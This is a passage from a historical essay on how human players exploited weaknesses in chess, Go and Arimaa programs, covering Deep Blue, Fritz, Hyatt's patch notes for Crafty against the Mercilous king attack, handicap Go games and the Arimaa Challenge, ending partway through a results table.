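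The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen found a more specific weakness in 1993, in a four-game match against a prototype of the next machine. Two bishops are usually stronger than a bishop and a knight, so programs commonly give a bonus for having both. Larsen traded off the machine's knights, left it with both bishops and kept the position closed, which limited the bishops. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, concluded that the program should have been programmed to exchange pawns and open lines. The team adjusted the program after the first game, and it drew the remaining three. The program had also been limiting its search depth in complex positions by mistake, so the bishops may not account for the whole improvement.

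Some repairs caused new problems. The chips in this generation could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make endings much more likely to be drawn. Campbell and colleagues patched this in software, which slowed the machine down and produced odd search results at the boundary between the software and the chips. They kept the patch because the missing knowledge mattered more than these drawbacks.

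Hsu wrote in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that Deep Thought could hold its own with grandmasters in tournaments but not in matches, because in a match they study a machine's mistakes and "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". He wanted the new chip to have few weaknesses, and only ones that were hard to exploit. To that end, he wanted an evaluation term for every known computer weakness and a connection for external hardware in case new ones appeared. The team ran out of time and never used the connection.

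### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov after offering a pawn. Kasparov saw the offer as a sign of real positional understanding. As he explained in *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*, he later learned that the machine had only calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later. This reassured him, and he won three of the remaining five games and drew two.

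In those games he tried to give the program nothing concrete to calculate towards. If it could not win material or attack the king, it made aimless moves. He also changed the move order of a well-known opening so that the program had to start calculating, and it failed to find a good plan. He thought his biggest advantage may have been that he could "figure out its priorities" and adjust, while the machine could not do the same to him. In the last game he advanced his pawns to a5, b6 and c5, shutting in a black bishop on b8 and a rook on a8. The two pieces are worth eight points on Shannon's scale, but they took almost no part in the rest of the game.

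The IBM team judged that the search was good enough and spent most of the next 15 months on the evaluation function. Campbell and colleagues describe these changes:

- A new chip recognised over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. Some of the new ones answered problems seen in the 1996 games and in test games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster with an excellent record against computers.
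- An automatic tool looked for features whose weights seemed to make little difference, on the theory that they needed more context. The team then reworked several, including mobility, king safety and the value of rooks on files.
- Another tool found that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, and the team raised them.
- Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, chosen to suit the machine. A small "override" book allowed corrections just before a game.

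Deep Blue also had a defence against players who left the opening book early. Its "extended book" summarised 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus, sometimes as much as half a pawn, to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or successfully. Deep Blue still searched, but it played a familiar move if that move's score was close enough to the best. When an unusual move order took the game out of the prepared lines, the machine could therefore still use some guidance from human games.

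The reworked rule for rooks was relevant to slow play. A rook normally gets little credit for standing behind its own pawn. Deep Blue gave it about half the value of an open file if that pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn, since the capture would open the file. The program could therefore position its rooks for a breakthrough that was too far ahead for its search to find. Campbell and colleagues say that this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

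Kasparov won the first game of that match in textbook anti-computer style. He gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, and none of his pieces crossed the middle of the board. In the second game he chose a closed opening, but Deep Blue outplayed him. It played a quiet bishop move instead of a queen move that won material immediately, a choice Kasparov thought only the best human players could find. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, attribute the choice to a longer search. The queen move's score fell during the search, so the program continued for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three and found that the bishop move kept the gain without giving Kasparov compensation.

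Kasparov resigned that game in a position he could have drawn with a long series of checks, which ran slightly beyond Deep Blue's search. Deep Blue was still subject to the horizon effect, but Kasparov, the opponent best placed to exploit it, had stopped looking for such errors because he trusted the machine not to have missed a draw.

The next three games were drawn. Kasparov avoided standard openings and got good positions in all three. The computer's play in the fourth game, which Schaeffer and Plaat call planless, helped him, but he could not turn any of these positions into a win. In the sixth game he chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played, made a well-known mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves.

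It is less clear how much the team changed the machine between games. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov wrote that IBM claimed it could change the machine's style and evaluation during the match. The team could not add new features to the chips, but it could adjust their weights and make last-minute changes through the override book. In MIT Technology Review's *I was there when AI mastered chess* (2022), Kasparov said that IBM had kept the training games secret, so he could not prepare as he would for a human opponent. He had planned for computers in general, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had refused to believe that this one could be much better than commercial programs.

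### Fritz in Bahrain and New York

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played eight games against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. Fritz was a commercial program that examined about 3.5 million positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue. But when Kramnik used it on a laptop to analyze Deep Blue's 1997 games, he was surprised that it chose slightly better positional moves than Deep Blue had.

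Kramnik opened the first game against Fritz with the Berlin Defence, exchanged queens on the eighth move, and drew. Exchanging queens reduces the tactical danger and leaves more of the game to long-term judgement. He won the second and third games with the same conservative approach and led 3–1 at the halfway point. He then lost the fifth game after blundering a piece. In the sixth, still a point ahead, he sacrificed a piece for an attack, but Fritz withstood it and he resigned. Like Levy in 1978, he lost a game by abandoning a cautious approach that had been working.

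No pawns were exchanged in the seventh game of Kramnik's match against Fritz. Frans Morsch, Fritz's programmer, called this kind of closed position "our worst fear", according to The Chess Drum. The position gave Kramnik time to prepare the breakthrough he needed, but after two losses in a row he considered a pawn advance too risky and chose a slower plan. This gave Fritz time to threaten to take over the game, and Kramnik offered a draw.

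Kasparov met another version, X3D Fritz, in New York in November 2003. By then the Fritz team was choosing openings with the anti-computer style in mind. In the second game, Fritz answered Kasparov's Berlin Defence with a quieter fourth move that kept the queens on. Kasparov got a closed position anyway, because Fritz blocked the centre itself. He was gradually winning until he moved a rook to the wrong square and lost.

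The third game is the clearest example of the style. Kasparov, playing White, advanced a pawn to c5 on his sixth move and had another on b6 by the twelfth. Fritz again helped to lock the position by pushing its central pawn past White's. On move 14 it set a trap by offering a bishop that Kasparov could capture, but he would have lost his queen. Kasparov left the bishop alone, and Fritz moved it straight back. On move 16 Kasparov took a pawn that Black had no good way to defend. He then walked his king across to the corner behind his pawns, brought his pieces up one at a time and broke through on the queen's side.

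Black's only useful plan was to advance the f-pawn and attack on the other wing, but Fritz never moved that pawn in 45 moves. Karsten Müller, who annotated the game, wondered whether the programmers had discouraged the advance because it weakens the king. If so, a rule that is sensible in open positions kept Fritz from the only good plan in this closed one. According to ChessBase, which publishes Fritz, the program still scored its position as only about a pawn and a half worse when its operators resigned.

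The locked pawns were close to decisive against Fritz, but they would not have guaranteed an advantage against a strong human player. The Washington Times (2003) compared Kasparov's game with a 1948 game in which Samuel Reshevsky had nearly the same pawn chain against Paul Keres, and Keres won with Black. Kasparov thought the position was objectively unclear.

Levy, reviewing the match for ChessBase, blamed the choice of openings and advised programmers to avoid blocked pawn centres. The team nearly did this in the fourth game, using a prepared line that suited the program, and the game was soon drawn. This kind of repair leaves the evaluation function unchanged and tries to keep the engine out of positions it evaluates badly, so it works only while the opponent cooperates or the game stays within the opening book.

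### What the style won and what it cost

The locked positions gave players wins they would probably not have had otherwise. Levy and Kramnik both did better when they waited than when they attacked, and Keres's win makes it hard to attribute the result of Kasparov's third game to the position alone. Ratings also provide some evidence. In August 2000 the Swedish Computer Chess Association cut every rating on its list by 100 points because the best programs were scoring worse against people than the list predicted. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, Sonas (2003) quotes the association's chairman, who named human learning as one possible cause among several. The list had been based on games that Swedish players played between 1987 and 1991.

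Sonas, a statistician, also compared 30 players' results against computers with their style against people. In *How (not) to play chess against computers*, he reports that grandmasters such as Benjamin and Yasser Seirawan, who seldom won by sacrificing material, did considerably better against computers than their ratings predicted. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov, who sacrificed at least twice as often, performed at least 200 rating points below expectation. Under the standard rating formula, a shortfall of 200 points lowers an expected score of 50% to about 24%. These results support quiet play, but they don't prove that quiet players were exploiting a blind spot, since those players may only have given the machine fewer chances to out-calculate them. Bronstein's pawn offers show that sacrifices could work for a player who chose them well.

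The evidence that odd openings helped against computers is much weaker. Shabalov played an unusual second move to take the program WChess out of its opening book in 1994 and lost. Bronstein seems to have tried something similar against Hitech in 1990, spent six of nine moves on his queen and lost quickly. Sonas found that computers did badly in the Sicilian and King's Indian defences, which people considered tactical and therefore good for machines, but did well in the supposedly safer French Defence and Ruy Lopez. The King's Indian result is less surprising because that opening often leads to a blocked centre, but this doesn't explain the Sicilian result.

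These openings also kept players from playing at their normal strength. Kasparov excelled at attack and deep preparation, and in 1997 he gave up much of both. He later wrote that while playing anti-computer chess he "was also playing anti-Kasparov chess". With Black in the second game, he avoided odd openings because he thought them too dangerous, but the closed, passive line he chose didn't suit his style either. Soon after the match, he judged that the anti-computer strategy had worked perfectly in the first game and never again. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had played the better chess but failed to turn his chances into wins.

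That failure recurred in all three later matches, with Kasparov in 1997, Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov again in 2003 each losing a game to an elementary mistake. A slow plan requires a person to play accurately for hours, and the program can undo it after one tactical slip. Sonas found that computers scored progressively better over the course of head-to-head matches, but not tournaments, and thought human fatigue was the likely cause. If players had mainly become better at exploiting an engine during a match, the computers' scores should have fallen, as happened in 1996.

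The style therefore worked best for reaching good positions, especially closed ones, but as search got faster, any mistake made while trying to win those positions became steadily more damaging. At the Harvard Cup, where grandmasters played mostly microcomputer programs at 25 minutes a side, the human share of the points fell from 84% in 1989 to 65% in 1995. Kramnik lost his second match with Deep Fritz in 2006 and believed that by about 2010 no human had a chance. Hikaru Nakamura still beat the engine Rybka in a fast game in 2008, and humans stayed ahead for a few more years at the new board game Arimaa, but in ordinary chess matches the programs had become too strong for their remaining blind spots to decide the result.

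## One chess program's record of exploits and patches, 1995 to 2010

Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote Crafty as the successor to Cray Blitz, the program that Levy beat 4–0 in 1984. People could play Crafty on internet chess servers as many times as they liked, whereas Kasparov had only six games in 1997 to find Deep Blue's weaknesses. Hyatt gave away the source code, and at the top of the main file he kept notes on the faults he found and the changes he made in each version. We can use these notes to follow a single exploit from the first patch to the last.

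The Linux distribution Debian still offers Crafty's *main.c* for download. The file has notes on versions 1.0 to 23.4, the last of them from 2010. The entries from the 1990s have no dates, but Hyatt marked 10.18 as the Jakarta version and 13.10 as the Paris version, after two computer chess championships. The ICGA, which runs these championships, lists them under 1996 and 1997. According to the ICGA's 1997 description, Crafty had about 37,000 lines of code, some 3,000 of them for evaluation, and searched around 100,000 moves a second.

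Hyatt had long written rules in response to defeats. In a newsgroup post signed Bob, he explained that some of Cray Blitz's evaluation rules addressed specific weaknesses from its tournament games. Crafty gave him far more games to learn from. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, it played over 100,000 games on chess servers in two years, or about 140 a day. In *Crafty and Recent Developments in Computer Chess*, Hyatt stressed the feedback he got from thousands of games on the Internet Chess Club, a popular server.

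Hyatt's opponents could learn too. In *Welcome to the world of Crafty!*, the manual for version 15, he told users that they had exactly the program that was playing on ICC. His licence required anyone who ran Crafty on a server to identify it as Crafty. An opponent could therefore read the evaluation function, practise against the program at home, and then find copies by name to play against. When the programmer Chris Whittington asked in a 1999 newsgroup thread what Crafty was for, Hyatt answered that he wanted people to have a working engine they could read, along with a history of its successes, failures and mixed results.

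### The Mercilous attack

An opponent playing as "mercilous" worked out how to checkmate Crafty with a direct attack on its king. Hyatt wrote his first patches against mercilous between the Paris tournament of 1997 and March 1999, in versions 14.2 to 14.11. By March 1999, he was already discussing the parallel search that arrived with version 15.

In Crafty 14.2, Hyatt added code to recognise a pawn formation called the Stonewall. White places pawns on d4 and f4, usually with another on e3, to control the e5 square firmly. White can then put a knight there and bring other pieces towards Black's castled king. The attack develops so slowly that a search of limited depth detects the danger late. The new code lowered Crafty's score when it faced this formation as Black, or its mirror image as White, so that the search would avoid these positions while it still could.

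The note for 14.6 is the first to mention the "Mercilous" code. Hyatt described it as already in the program, so the Stonewall detector was probably its first version. By then Mercilous had found a new variation in which he gave up a knight, a rook and a bishop to force mate. On Shannon's scale these pieces are worth 11 points, more than a queen. A program that relied heavily on material would have scored itself as winning easily until its search reached the mate. Hyatt changed the code to recognise the variation.

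In version 14.7 he restricted the special scoring to games against Mercilous and other players on a list that the program's operator could extend. He gave no reason, but he probably did this because similar pawns appear in many ordinary games, where the penalty would make Crafty avoid good positions.

By version 14.9, Mercilous and one other player had found another variation of the attack, and Hyatt extended the code again. In 14.11 he turned it on against everyone, not just listed players, because of what he called a "rash" of these attacks on the chess servers. The attack was much easier to copy than to invent, since anyone who had watched it in a server game could rehearse it against Crafty at home. A list of names gave no protection against a new attacker, or against a known one with a new account.

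Crafty's popularity made the exploit more useful. Many people ran their own copies on the servers, some altered and under other names, and an attack that worked against one copy would usually work against the rest. Each copy stayed vulnerable until its operator installed the new version.

Hyatt was still adjusting the defence years later. In version 18.0 he dropped the list of special players and made Crafty check automatically for what he called the "trojan horse" when a key position appeared on the board. This was probably the same attack that the Mercilous code had been written to counter, since the list had existed to switch that code on. He also made Crafty use its search, rather than its opening book, to decide whether to castle when White had set up a Stonewall. A bug in this patch made Crafty reject every book move against the Stonewall, not just castling, until he fixed it in 19.0.

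He removed the Stonewall detector in version 19.15, between 2003 and 2005, because the program no longer seemed to need it. He removed the trojan horse check in version 23.4, in 2010, when he judged that the search had become deep enough to do without it. In all, ten versions have notes on this family of attacks.

### Bad trades that kept coming back

Crafty had another serious fault, which opponents did not need to provoke. It gave up pieces for pawns, or made other uneven trades, and then slowly lost. Version 3.8 often sacrificed the exchange (a rook for a bishop or knight) because small positional bonuses added up to more than the lost material. In 4.0 Hyatt changed the value of a pawn from 100 units to 1,000 to allow finer adjustments, and hoped that this had solved the problem. But the notes for at least sixteen versions from 4.0 to 21.5 mention bad trades.

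Many of these trades look reasonable on Shannon's scale. Crafty used this scale in some versions and departed from it slightly in others.

| Version | Trade that Hyatt wanted to stop | Change in the material count |
|---|---|---|
| 8.17 | Queen for a rook and a bishop, to avoid losing a pawn | −1, the same as losing the pawn |
| 12.3 | Bishop or knight for three pawns | 0 |
| 14.4 | Queen for two rooks | +1 |
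| 14.8 | Knight for two pawns, to avoid losing a pawn | −1, the same as losing the pawn |
| 15.13 | Two bishops or knights for a rook and a pawn | 0 |

When two moves led to equal material counts, Crafty chose between them on positional terms, which could be large. Shearer (1997) posted the program's score for a position in which White was a pawn ahead. Crafty gave White 1.000 for material, then deducted 0.365 for the placement of the pieces, 0.080 for the pawns and 0.050 for development, leaving 0.505. Terms this large can easily decide the choice between a knight and three pawns. Hyatt noted in 9.28 that the positional gains from such trades often slowly vanished, although the loss of the piece was permanent.

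Hyatt's most direct remedy was to raise the value of pieces, as he did in 8.17, 9.28 and 12.3, but a piece's value affects every trade that involves it. If a bishop or knight rises from 3 points to 4, giving one up for three pawns loses a full point, as intended. But sacrificing the exchange then loses one point instead of two, and that sacrifice was the fault he had started with. Raising the queen's value, as he did in 14.4, has a similar effect. At 10½ points a queen is worth more than two rooks, but giving three bishops or knights for a queen seems to gain 1½ points, and Hyatt classed that trade as a mistake too in 15.19.

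If a bishop or knight is worth 3½ pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 10¼, every trade in the table scores worse than the alternative. But the margins are small. Trading a queen for two rooks loses only a quarter of a point, and trading a knight for three pawns loses half a point, so positional terms like those in Shearer's example could still reverse the choice. A designer can widen the margins by making pieces worth even more pawns, but the program will then undervalue pawns in endings, where three of them can beat a knight.

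Hyatt also tried shrinking the positional terms. In version 9.22 he halved all of them except king safety. By 9.25 the program was neglecting passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, so he raised their scores again. He cut all positional scores by a quarter in 13.1 and began to restore them in 14.12. He halved them in 16.7, then restored most of the older values in 16.10 because the program had played well with them.

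No single bonus for a passed pawn suits every position. In *Rebel-Crafty NPS Challenge*, Ban (1997) thought a passed pawn on e5 was ruining Black's game, while Crafty, playing Black, counted it as a big asset. Hyatt had described a similar case in 9.25. Crafty had given a high score to a position with a protected passed pawn on d5, even though its own pawns badly cramped its pieces.

A separate rule for uneven trades worked better. Hyatt introduced it in 14.8, and by 14.12 he considered the problem of a piece for two pawns basically solved, so he could raise the positional scores that he had lowered to prevent it. He extended the rule in 15.13, corrected it in 15.18 and replaced it with a simpler test in 15.19:

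- If both sides had matching rooks and queens, but one had an extra bishop or knight, the program assumed that the other side had traded a piece for pawns, and lowered that side's score.
- If the rooks and queens didn't match, and one side had at least two extra bishops or knights, the program assumed that the other side had given two of them for a rook or three for a queen, and lowered that side's score.

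This meant the piece values could be set to suit ordinary positions, but the rule needed exceptions. In version 18.0, Hyatt turned it off in endgames. In 19.0, he reduced the penalty for sacrificing the exchange, which the program had been treating as no better than giving up a rook for two pawns. Another mistake allowed some trades of a piece for three pawns until he fixed it in 19.20, the version for the 2005 world championship.

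### Trapped pieces, drawn endings and sudden jumps

Material counts also go wrong when a piece cannot escape. A white knight on c7 can attack both a king on e8 and a rook on a8. Crafty would give up a piece to reach such a fork, take the rook and score itself about two points ahead. The knight was then often stuck in the corner. When Black captured it, Crafty had given two pieces for a rook and a pawn, or worse.

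In version 9.15, Hyatt added a large penalty for a knight in a corner if neither of its two exits was safe. The program tested each exit by working out the captures that could follow there. It already had a similar rule for bishops trapped on a2, a7, h2 or h7. Such rules apply only to the pieces and squares the programmer has listed, so neither covers the bishop behind locked pawns on h8 in Müller and Schaeffer's example. Rules of this kind can also penalize the wrong positions. In version 10.3, Hyatt fixed a rule for trapped rooks that had been lowering the score when no rook was trapped.

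A correct rule can still lead to bad moves. A bishop and a pawn on the a- or h-file generally cannot win if the bishop is on the wrong colour to control the pawn's promotion square, because the defending king can reach that corner and cannot be driven out. Crafty scored this ending as a draw only when the defender had no pawns left. If the defender still had one, the material count put Crafty three points ahead. Capturing that pawn lowered the score to zero, so Crafty often avoided capturing it. This was a new form of Berliner's blemish effect, in which accurate chess knowledge caused the jump in score.

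In version 9.28, Hyatt extended the rule to positions where the defender still had a pawn, so capturing it no longer caused a drop in the score. The notes for at least eight later versions describe corrections or extensions to the rules for endings with these pawns. In some cases the program had declared a draw when the defending king could not reach the corner in time, and in others it had missed a real draw. In version 23.1, Hyatt made the program divide the score by ten, instead of setting it to a draw, when the side that was ahead had no realistic winning chances. This kept the score close to zero but still let it guide the search to the better of two moves.

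Other jumps came from dividing the game into phases. In version 8.12, Hyatt found a gap between the opening and the middlegame in which Crafty scored its pawns as if the endgame had begun, which made it suddenly push a pawn at the edge of the board. Crafty also at one time ignored king safety when the pieces, not counting pawns, fell below 16 points, so it weakened its king while the opponent still had plenty of pieces to attack with. In version 11.13, Hyatt lowered the endgame threshold from 13 points to 9 because a queen and a bishop together can be very dangerous to a king.

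Moving the threshold only changed where the score jumped. An opponent who knew the threshold could trade pieces until the total fell just below it, then attack. Berliner had dealt with such jumps in backgammon by letting scores change gradually. In version 16.0, Hyatt removed most of the jumps the same way, making the scores change gradually as pieces left the board.

### Different rules for different opponents

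Hyatt also had Crafty play differently depending on its opponent. Against people, it applied a penalty of up to 0.66 of a pawn to draws so that it would keep trying to win. At the highest penalty, it would choose a position it scored at −0.60, more than half a pawn behind, over repeating moves for a draw. In version 16.4, Hyatt reduced the penalty because it sometimes led Crafty to turn down a draw and end up in a lost position. He had noticed a milder form of this problem in version 10.8, when Crafty accepted positional weaknesses to avoid repeating moves against computers.

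Some players blocked the pawns in game after game to get easy draws against Crafty. From version 8.15 onwards, Hyatt repeatedly adjusted the pawn scores so that the program would keep its pawns free to move. In 13.0 he added a more detailed evaluation of blocked pawns, but turned it off against computers. In 16.12 he added a list of "blockers", players who kept locking the position, so that Crafty could treat them differently. He also added a setting that strengthened or weakened its scores for blocked positions.

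These adjustments let Hyatt respond strongly to one opponent's style without changing how the program played against everyone else. They worked only if the server identified the opponent correctly and somebody had already noticed the problem. In version 17.0 he extended this approach by adding a separate opening book for games against computers, so that Crafty could avoid unsound openings that were good enough against people. By version 19.14, an operator could assign an opening book and a set of evaluation weights to a specific opponent by name.

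### Learning from lost games

Shannon had worried that a person could beat a machine once and then repeat the same moves. On a server, an opponent could try this over and over. Hyatt added book learning in version 11.8 so that the program would respond to a bad opening without Hyatt having to notice it first.

After Crafty left its opening book, it recorded its scores for the next ten moves. If they were very good or very bad, it calculated a "learn value" and added it to the totals for the book moves it had played. The last book move received the full value, and earlier moves received less. When the program next consulted its book, it could use these totals to choose a move.

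Hyatt revised the way the program divided the blame several times. At first, the second-last move received half the value and the one before it a third. In version 11.13 he made the shares decline evenly, so that with 20 moves they were 20/20, 19/20, 18/20 and so on. Neither method took account of where the program had had a choice, so in version 14.4 he based the shares on that. Suppose the learn value is −0.60 and the last choice was between three moves. The chosen move and all the forced book moves after it receive −0.60. The moves before it, back to the previous choice, receive a third of that, or −0.20. A bad decision on move 2 could therefore receive the full penalty if the book had offered no alternatives afterwards.

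Crafty gave bad scores more weight than good ones, because good scores often came from an opponent's blunder, and it ignored scores near zero. Its learned values became steadily more negative until Hyatt included scores near zero in version 11.15. He also found a 30-move book line that led to checkmate in two moves. Spreading the huge score for a mate over the line would have made its last 26 moves look unplayable, so he limited learned values to six pawns.

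The program could also become too predictable. One selection method in version 11.10 would repeat the first move to earn a positive total until it had lost often enough to bring the total below zero. In 11.11 Hyatt added an alternative that shifted all the totals so that the lowest became 1, then squared them. Totals of −3, 0 and +4 become 1, 4 and 8, with squares of 1, 16 and 64. If the program chooses in proportion to the squares, it plays the best move 79% of the time, the untried one 20% and the worst one about 1%.

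Crafty 11.15 added position learning for use after the opening. When the program's score suddenly dropped, it saved the position and the new score in a permanent file. At the start of later searches, it copied these entries into its table of already examined positions. If a ten-ply search reached one of them, it could use the earlier result instead of making a fresh estimate. The program could then avoid a trap several moves earlier than it had the first time. Hyatt limited saving to the first 15 moves after the opening book ended, because later positions were unlikely to come up again.

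In 14.12 he added a stricter option that marked an opening as "never" to be played again after a loss. This stopped an opponent from winning twice with the same line, but the opening did not always cause the loss. Crafty might have reached a good position and lost it 40 moves later. An opponent who won several games for unrelated reasons could make Crafty abandon several sound openings. Later versions learned from wins and draws as well.

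All these methods stored particular moves or positions. They worked well against someone who replayed a game exactly, but less well against someone who had understood why its moves worked. Mercilous kept finding new variations of the same attack, and a saved position from one variation would not match a position from another. Hyatt still had to describe the pattern of the attack in Crafty's code.

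### What it cost to find, copy and patch an exploit

Mercilous had the hardest job of the attackers. He had to find a formation that Crafty misjudged, avoid its tactics while he prepared, and work out which sacrifices led to mate, while the players who copied him needed only the moves. After Hyatt's patches, Mercilous had to look for new variations, and he found at least two.

Hyatt could write a detector for each variation once he had seen it, but not for variations nobody had played yet. Each patch could also introduce a new problem, as happened with the rejected book moves. Deeper search eventually made the special code unnecessary, but this took more than ten years, and most of the improvement was unrelated to Mercilous.

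Debian's copy of the notes gives little evidence of how well the patches worked. Hyatt did not record how many games Mercilous won or how the results changed after each version. No new variations appear after 14.9, which could mean that the defence held or that the attackers lost interest. The notes also cover only the faults Hyatt noticed, so they would not include a reliable way to draw that a player had found and kept quiet about.

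In the 1990s Hyatt often judged a change by a few test positions or his impression of the games. He wrote that one search change in version 9.28 seemed better but needed "close watching". A decade later he could test changes on a cluster of computers, and some old ideas did badly. In version 22.2 he removed two rules that extended the search after certain checks and mating threats. He had added versions of both in the 1990s, but tests of more than 30,000 games each showed that they didn't help and sometimes hurt. In version 22.4, setting a pawn penalty to zero gained 14 rating points.

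An improvement of 14 rating points raises an expected score of 50% to about 52%. If single-game results typically vary by about 0.4 of a point, that difference reaches twice the random error after about 1,600 games. Hyatt could not have detected most changes of this size by watching games on a server, so some of the successes he recorded in the 1990s may have been luck.

Large tests are much less useful for finding an exploit. They measure how well a program plays on average, usually against other programs, which may not use the Mercilous attack. Ten wins by one person would be only one in 10,000 of the games Crafty played on the servers in two years, so somebody would notice them only by looking at who is winning and how.

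## Practising against a program that cannot change: Go and Arimaa, 1998 to 2015

Hyatt's notes record which exploits worked against Crafty, but not how much an opponent gained by knowing them. Handicaps in Go offer a way to measure this gain. Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can even up the game by placing extra stones before it starts. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and a difference of one rank is worth about one stone. If somebody beats a program after giving it far more stones than the ranks predict, the difference roughly measures how much they gained by knowing its weaknesses.

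### A handicap of 29 stones

In August 1998, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe, the computer scientist Martin Müller gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. Handicaps between people rarely exceed nine stones. Müller was a 6-dan amateur, and Many Faces, written by David Fotland, was one of the strongest Go programs. A few months later, Many Faces won the Ing Cup, an annual tournament for programs.

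Müller describes the game in *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (2001). He first scattered stones around the board to look for weaknesses, but the program defended well. He then complicated the position in the bottom left corner, and by move 85 a large black group there had only one eye. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group needs two to be safe from capture. Many Faces used too many moves trying to save this group and attacking white stones in the centre. Much later, Müller cut off another group in the lower right. It seemed to have two safe eyes, but the program had missed how they depended on each other, and he killed the group. This made the game close, and he overtook the program in the endgame.

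Most of the program's moves were reasonable. Müller thought its main mistake was to fight a stronger player on even terms when it could have protected its lead with slow, safe moves. A program that only maximizes its points would behave this way, because an extra point counts the same whether it is ahead by two or two hundred. But Müller doubted that a safer style would have been enough. Janice Kim, a professional, had already beaten another leading program, HandTalk, after giving it a 25-stone handicap at an artificial intelligence conference in 1997.

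Many Faces did much better against strong players who were new to it. According to the website computer-go.info, which lists games between people and programs, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, each about 6 dan, gave Many Faces nine stones in November 1998 and won all three games. With 15 stones, the program beat a Korean trainee in 2001 and a 13-year-old of about 6 dan in 2005. These results suggest that a fair handicap was between nine and 15 stones, and that Müller therefore gave the program 14 to 20 too many.

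This probably overstates the value of what Müller knew about the program. The program may have improved between 1998 and the games it won at 15 stones. The 13-year-old was nervous on stage and gave up points to avoid blunders. Extra stones may also be worth less when Black already has many. Müller studied Go programs in general, so his win doesn't show how much he gained from knowing this one.

### What practice was worth

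Jean-loup Gailly's games are better evidence about practice because he was a much weaker player. He was a 5-kyu amateur, about ten ranks below the young players who tested the programs for the Ing Foundation's prizes. HandTalk won two of three games against such players when given a 13-stone handicap in 1995, and two of three when given 11 in 1997. If it was 11 to 13 stones weaker than them, Gailly should have been able to give it a handicap of one to three stones.

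Müller's collection *Computer Go Game Records* includes games that Gailly won against HandTalk after giving it handicaps of 12, 13 and 14 stones, the last by 117 points. The table on computer-go.info also lists a 1998 win at 17 stones, at least 14 more than expected from his rank. He was playing the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament version. According to the website, a more important factor was that he had spent many games learning to exploit the program. It estimates that persistent practice against one program can be worth "nine stones or even more".

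Gailly also beat Go++ at a 20-stone handicap in 1998, but lost to it at nine stones in a game listed under 2003. The later game was probably against a new version, so much of what he had learned about the old one may no longer have worked. There was only one game at each handicap, so he may also just have played badly.

People could also learn from a few games. At the Taiwan Open in February 2009, several players met MoGo, a program running on a supercomputer, in short series. In the five series where each side won at least one game, the person always lost the first game and won the rest. Four of these series had two games and one had four, so if the order of wins and losses were random, the chance of this pattern would be (1/2)⁴ × 1/4, or one in 64. The players may have learned from their first games or from talking to each other, although the order in which they played Black and White could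 also have mattered.

MoGo was harder to exploit than HandTalk. It judged a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, so an opponent could not be sure it would repeat a blunder. By 2008 all the leading Go programs used this method, and computer-go.info describes its warning about practised opponents as less relevant from then on.

### A game designed to resist search

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He wanted a game that people could play with a chess set and learn easily, but that computers would find difficult. Each side has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, in descending order of strength. The players begin by arranging their pieces however they like on their own two back rows. The rest of the rules are short:

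- A turn consists of up to four steps, which a player can divide among several pieces. A step moves a piece to a neighbouring empty square, but not diagonally, and rabbits cannot step backwards.
- A piece can push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it, which takes two steps.
- A piece next to a stronger enemy piece cannot move unless it has a friendly piece beside it.
- Four squares are traps. A piece on a trap leaves the board if it has no friendly piece beside it.
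- A player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

With four steps to divide among 16 pieces, an Arimaa player has about 17,000 different moves in an average turn, compared with about 30 in chess. After one turn by each side, there are about 290 million (17,000²) lines to consider. A chess program reaches that number between its fifth and sixth ply. Players also choose how to arrange their pieces at the start, and each side has nearly 65 million possible arrangements, so an opening book is of little use.

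A large number of possible moves is a problem for people too. Juhnke (2014), in *Creating computer-resistant chess variants*, says Syed first tried something close to chess with four moves a turn. He dropped it because the whole board could change in one turn, which would have helped computers. In Arimaa the pieces move slowly, so a player can recognise a group of nearby pieces and plan around it for several turns. Juhnke, who won the Arimaa world championship twice, compares this to the locked pawns that people wanted in chess games against computers.

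Slow movement also makes the evaluation function more important. An elephant can defend any trap, and no piece can push it away, so the two elephants often end up in a long standoff. Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (2015) identifies these positions as a major obstacle for programs, because they contain few captures for a search to find and players make progress by gradual manoeuvring.

### The terms of the Challenge

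Syed (2015) recalls that in 2003 he offered $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020. The rules of the *2004 Arimaa Challenge* required the year's best program to play eight games against one person, on an ordinary computer costing no more than about $1,000. Later matches usually had three human defenders, who each played three games.

The rules were unusually favourable to the human side. After submitting their programs for the playoffs, programmers could not alter them by hand until the match was over, though a program could change itself automatically between games. The human player could study a program's past games. To qualify, a program had to play at least 20 rated games in the public Arimaa gameroom, including at least six against people. After the match, the organisers made the playoff programs available there for anyone to practise against.

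IBM's team and Hyatt could adjust their programs between games. In the Arimaa Challenge, a weakness that a player found in the first game remained in the last, unless the program's own learning had removed it. The Challenge therefore tested whether a program could withstand opponents who had time to study it.

### Eleven years of human wins

People won the Challenge every year until 2015. The scores come from the organisers' page, *The Arimaa Challenge*, with the human score first. In a handicap game, the person started without the named piece.

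| Year | Program | Score | Handicap games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bomb | 8–0 | Rabbit, won |
| 2005 | Bomb | 7–1 | – |
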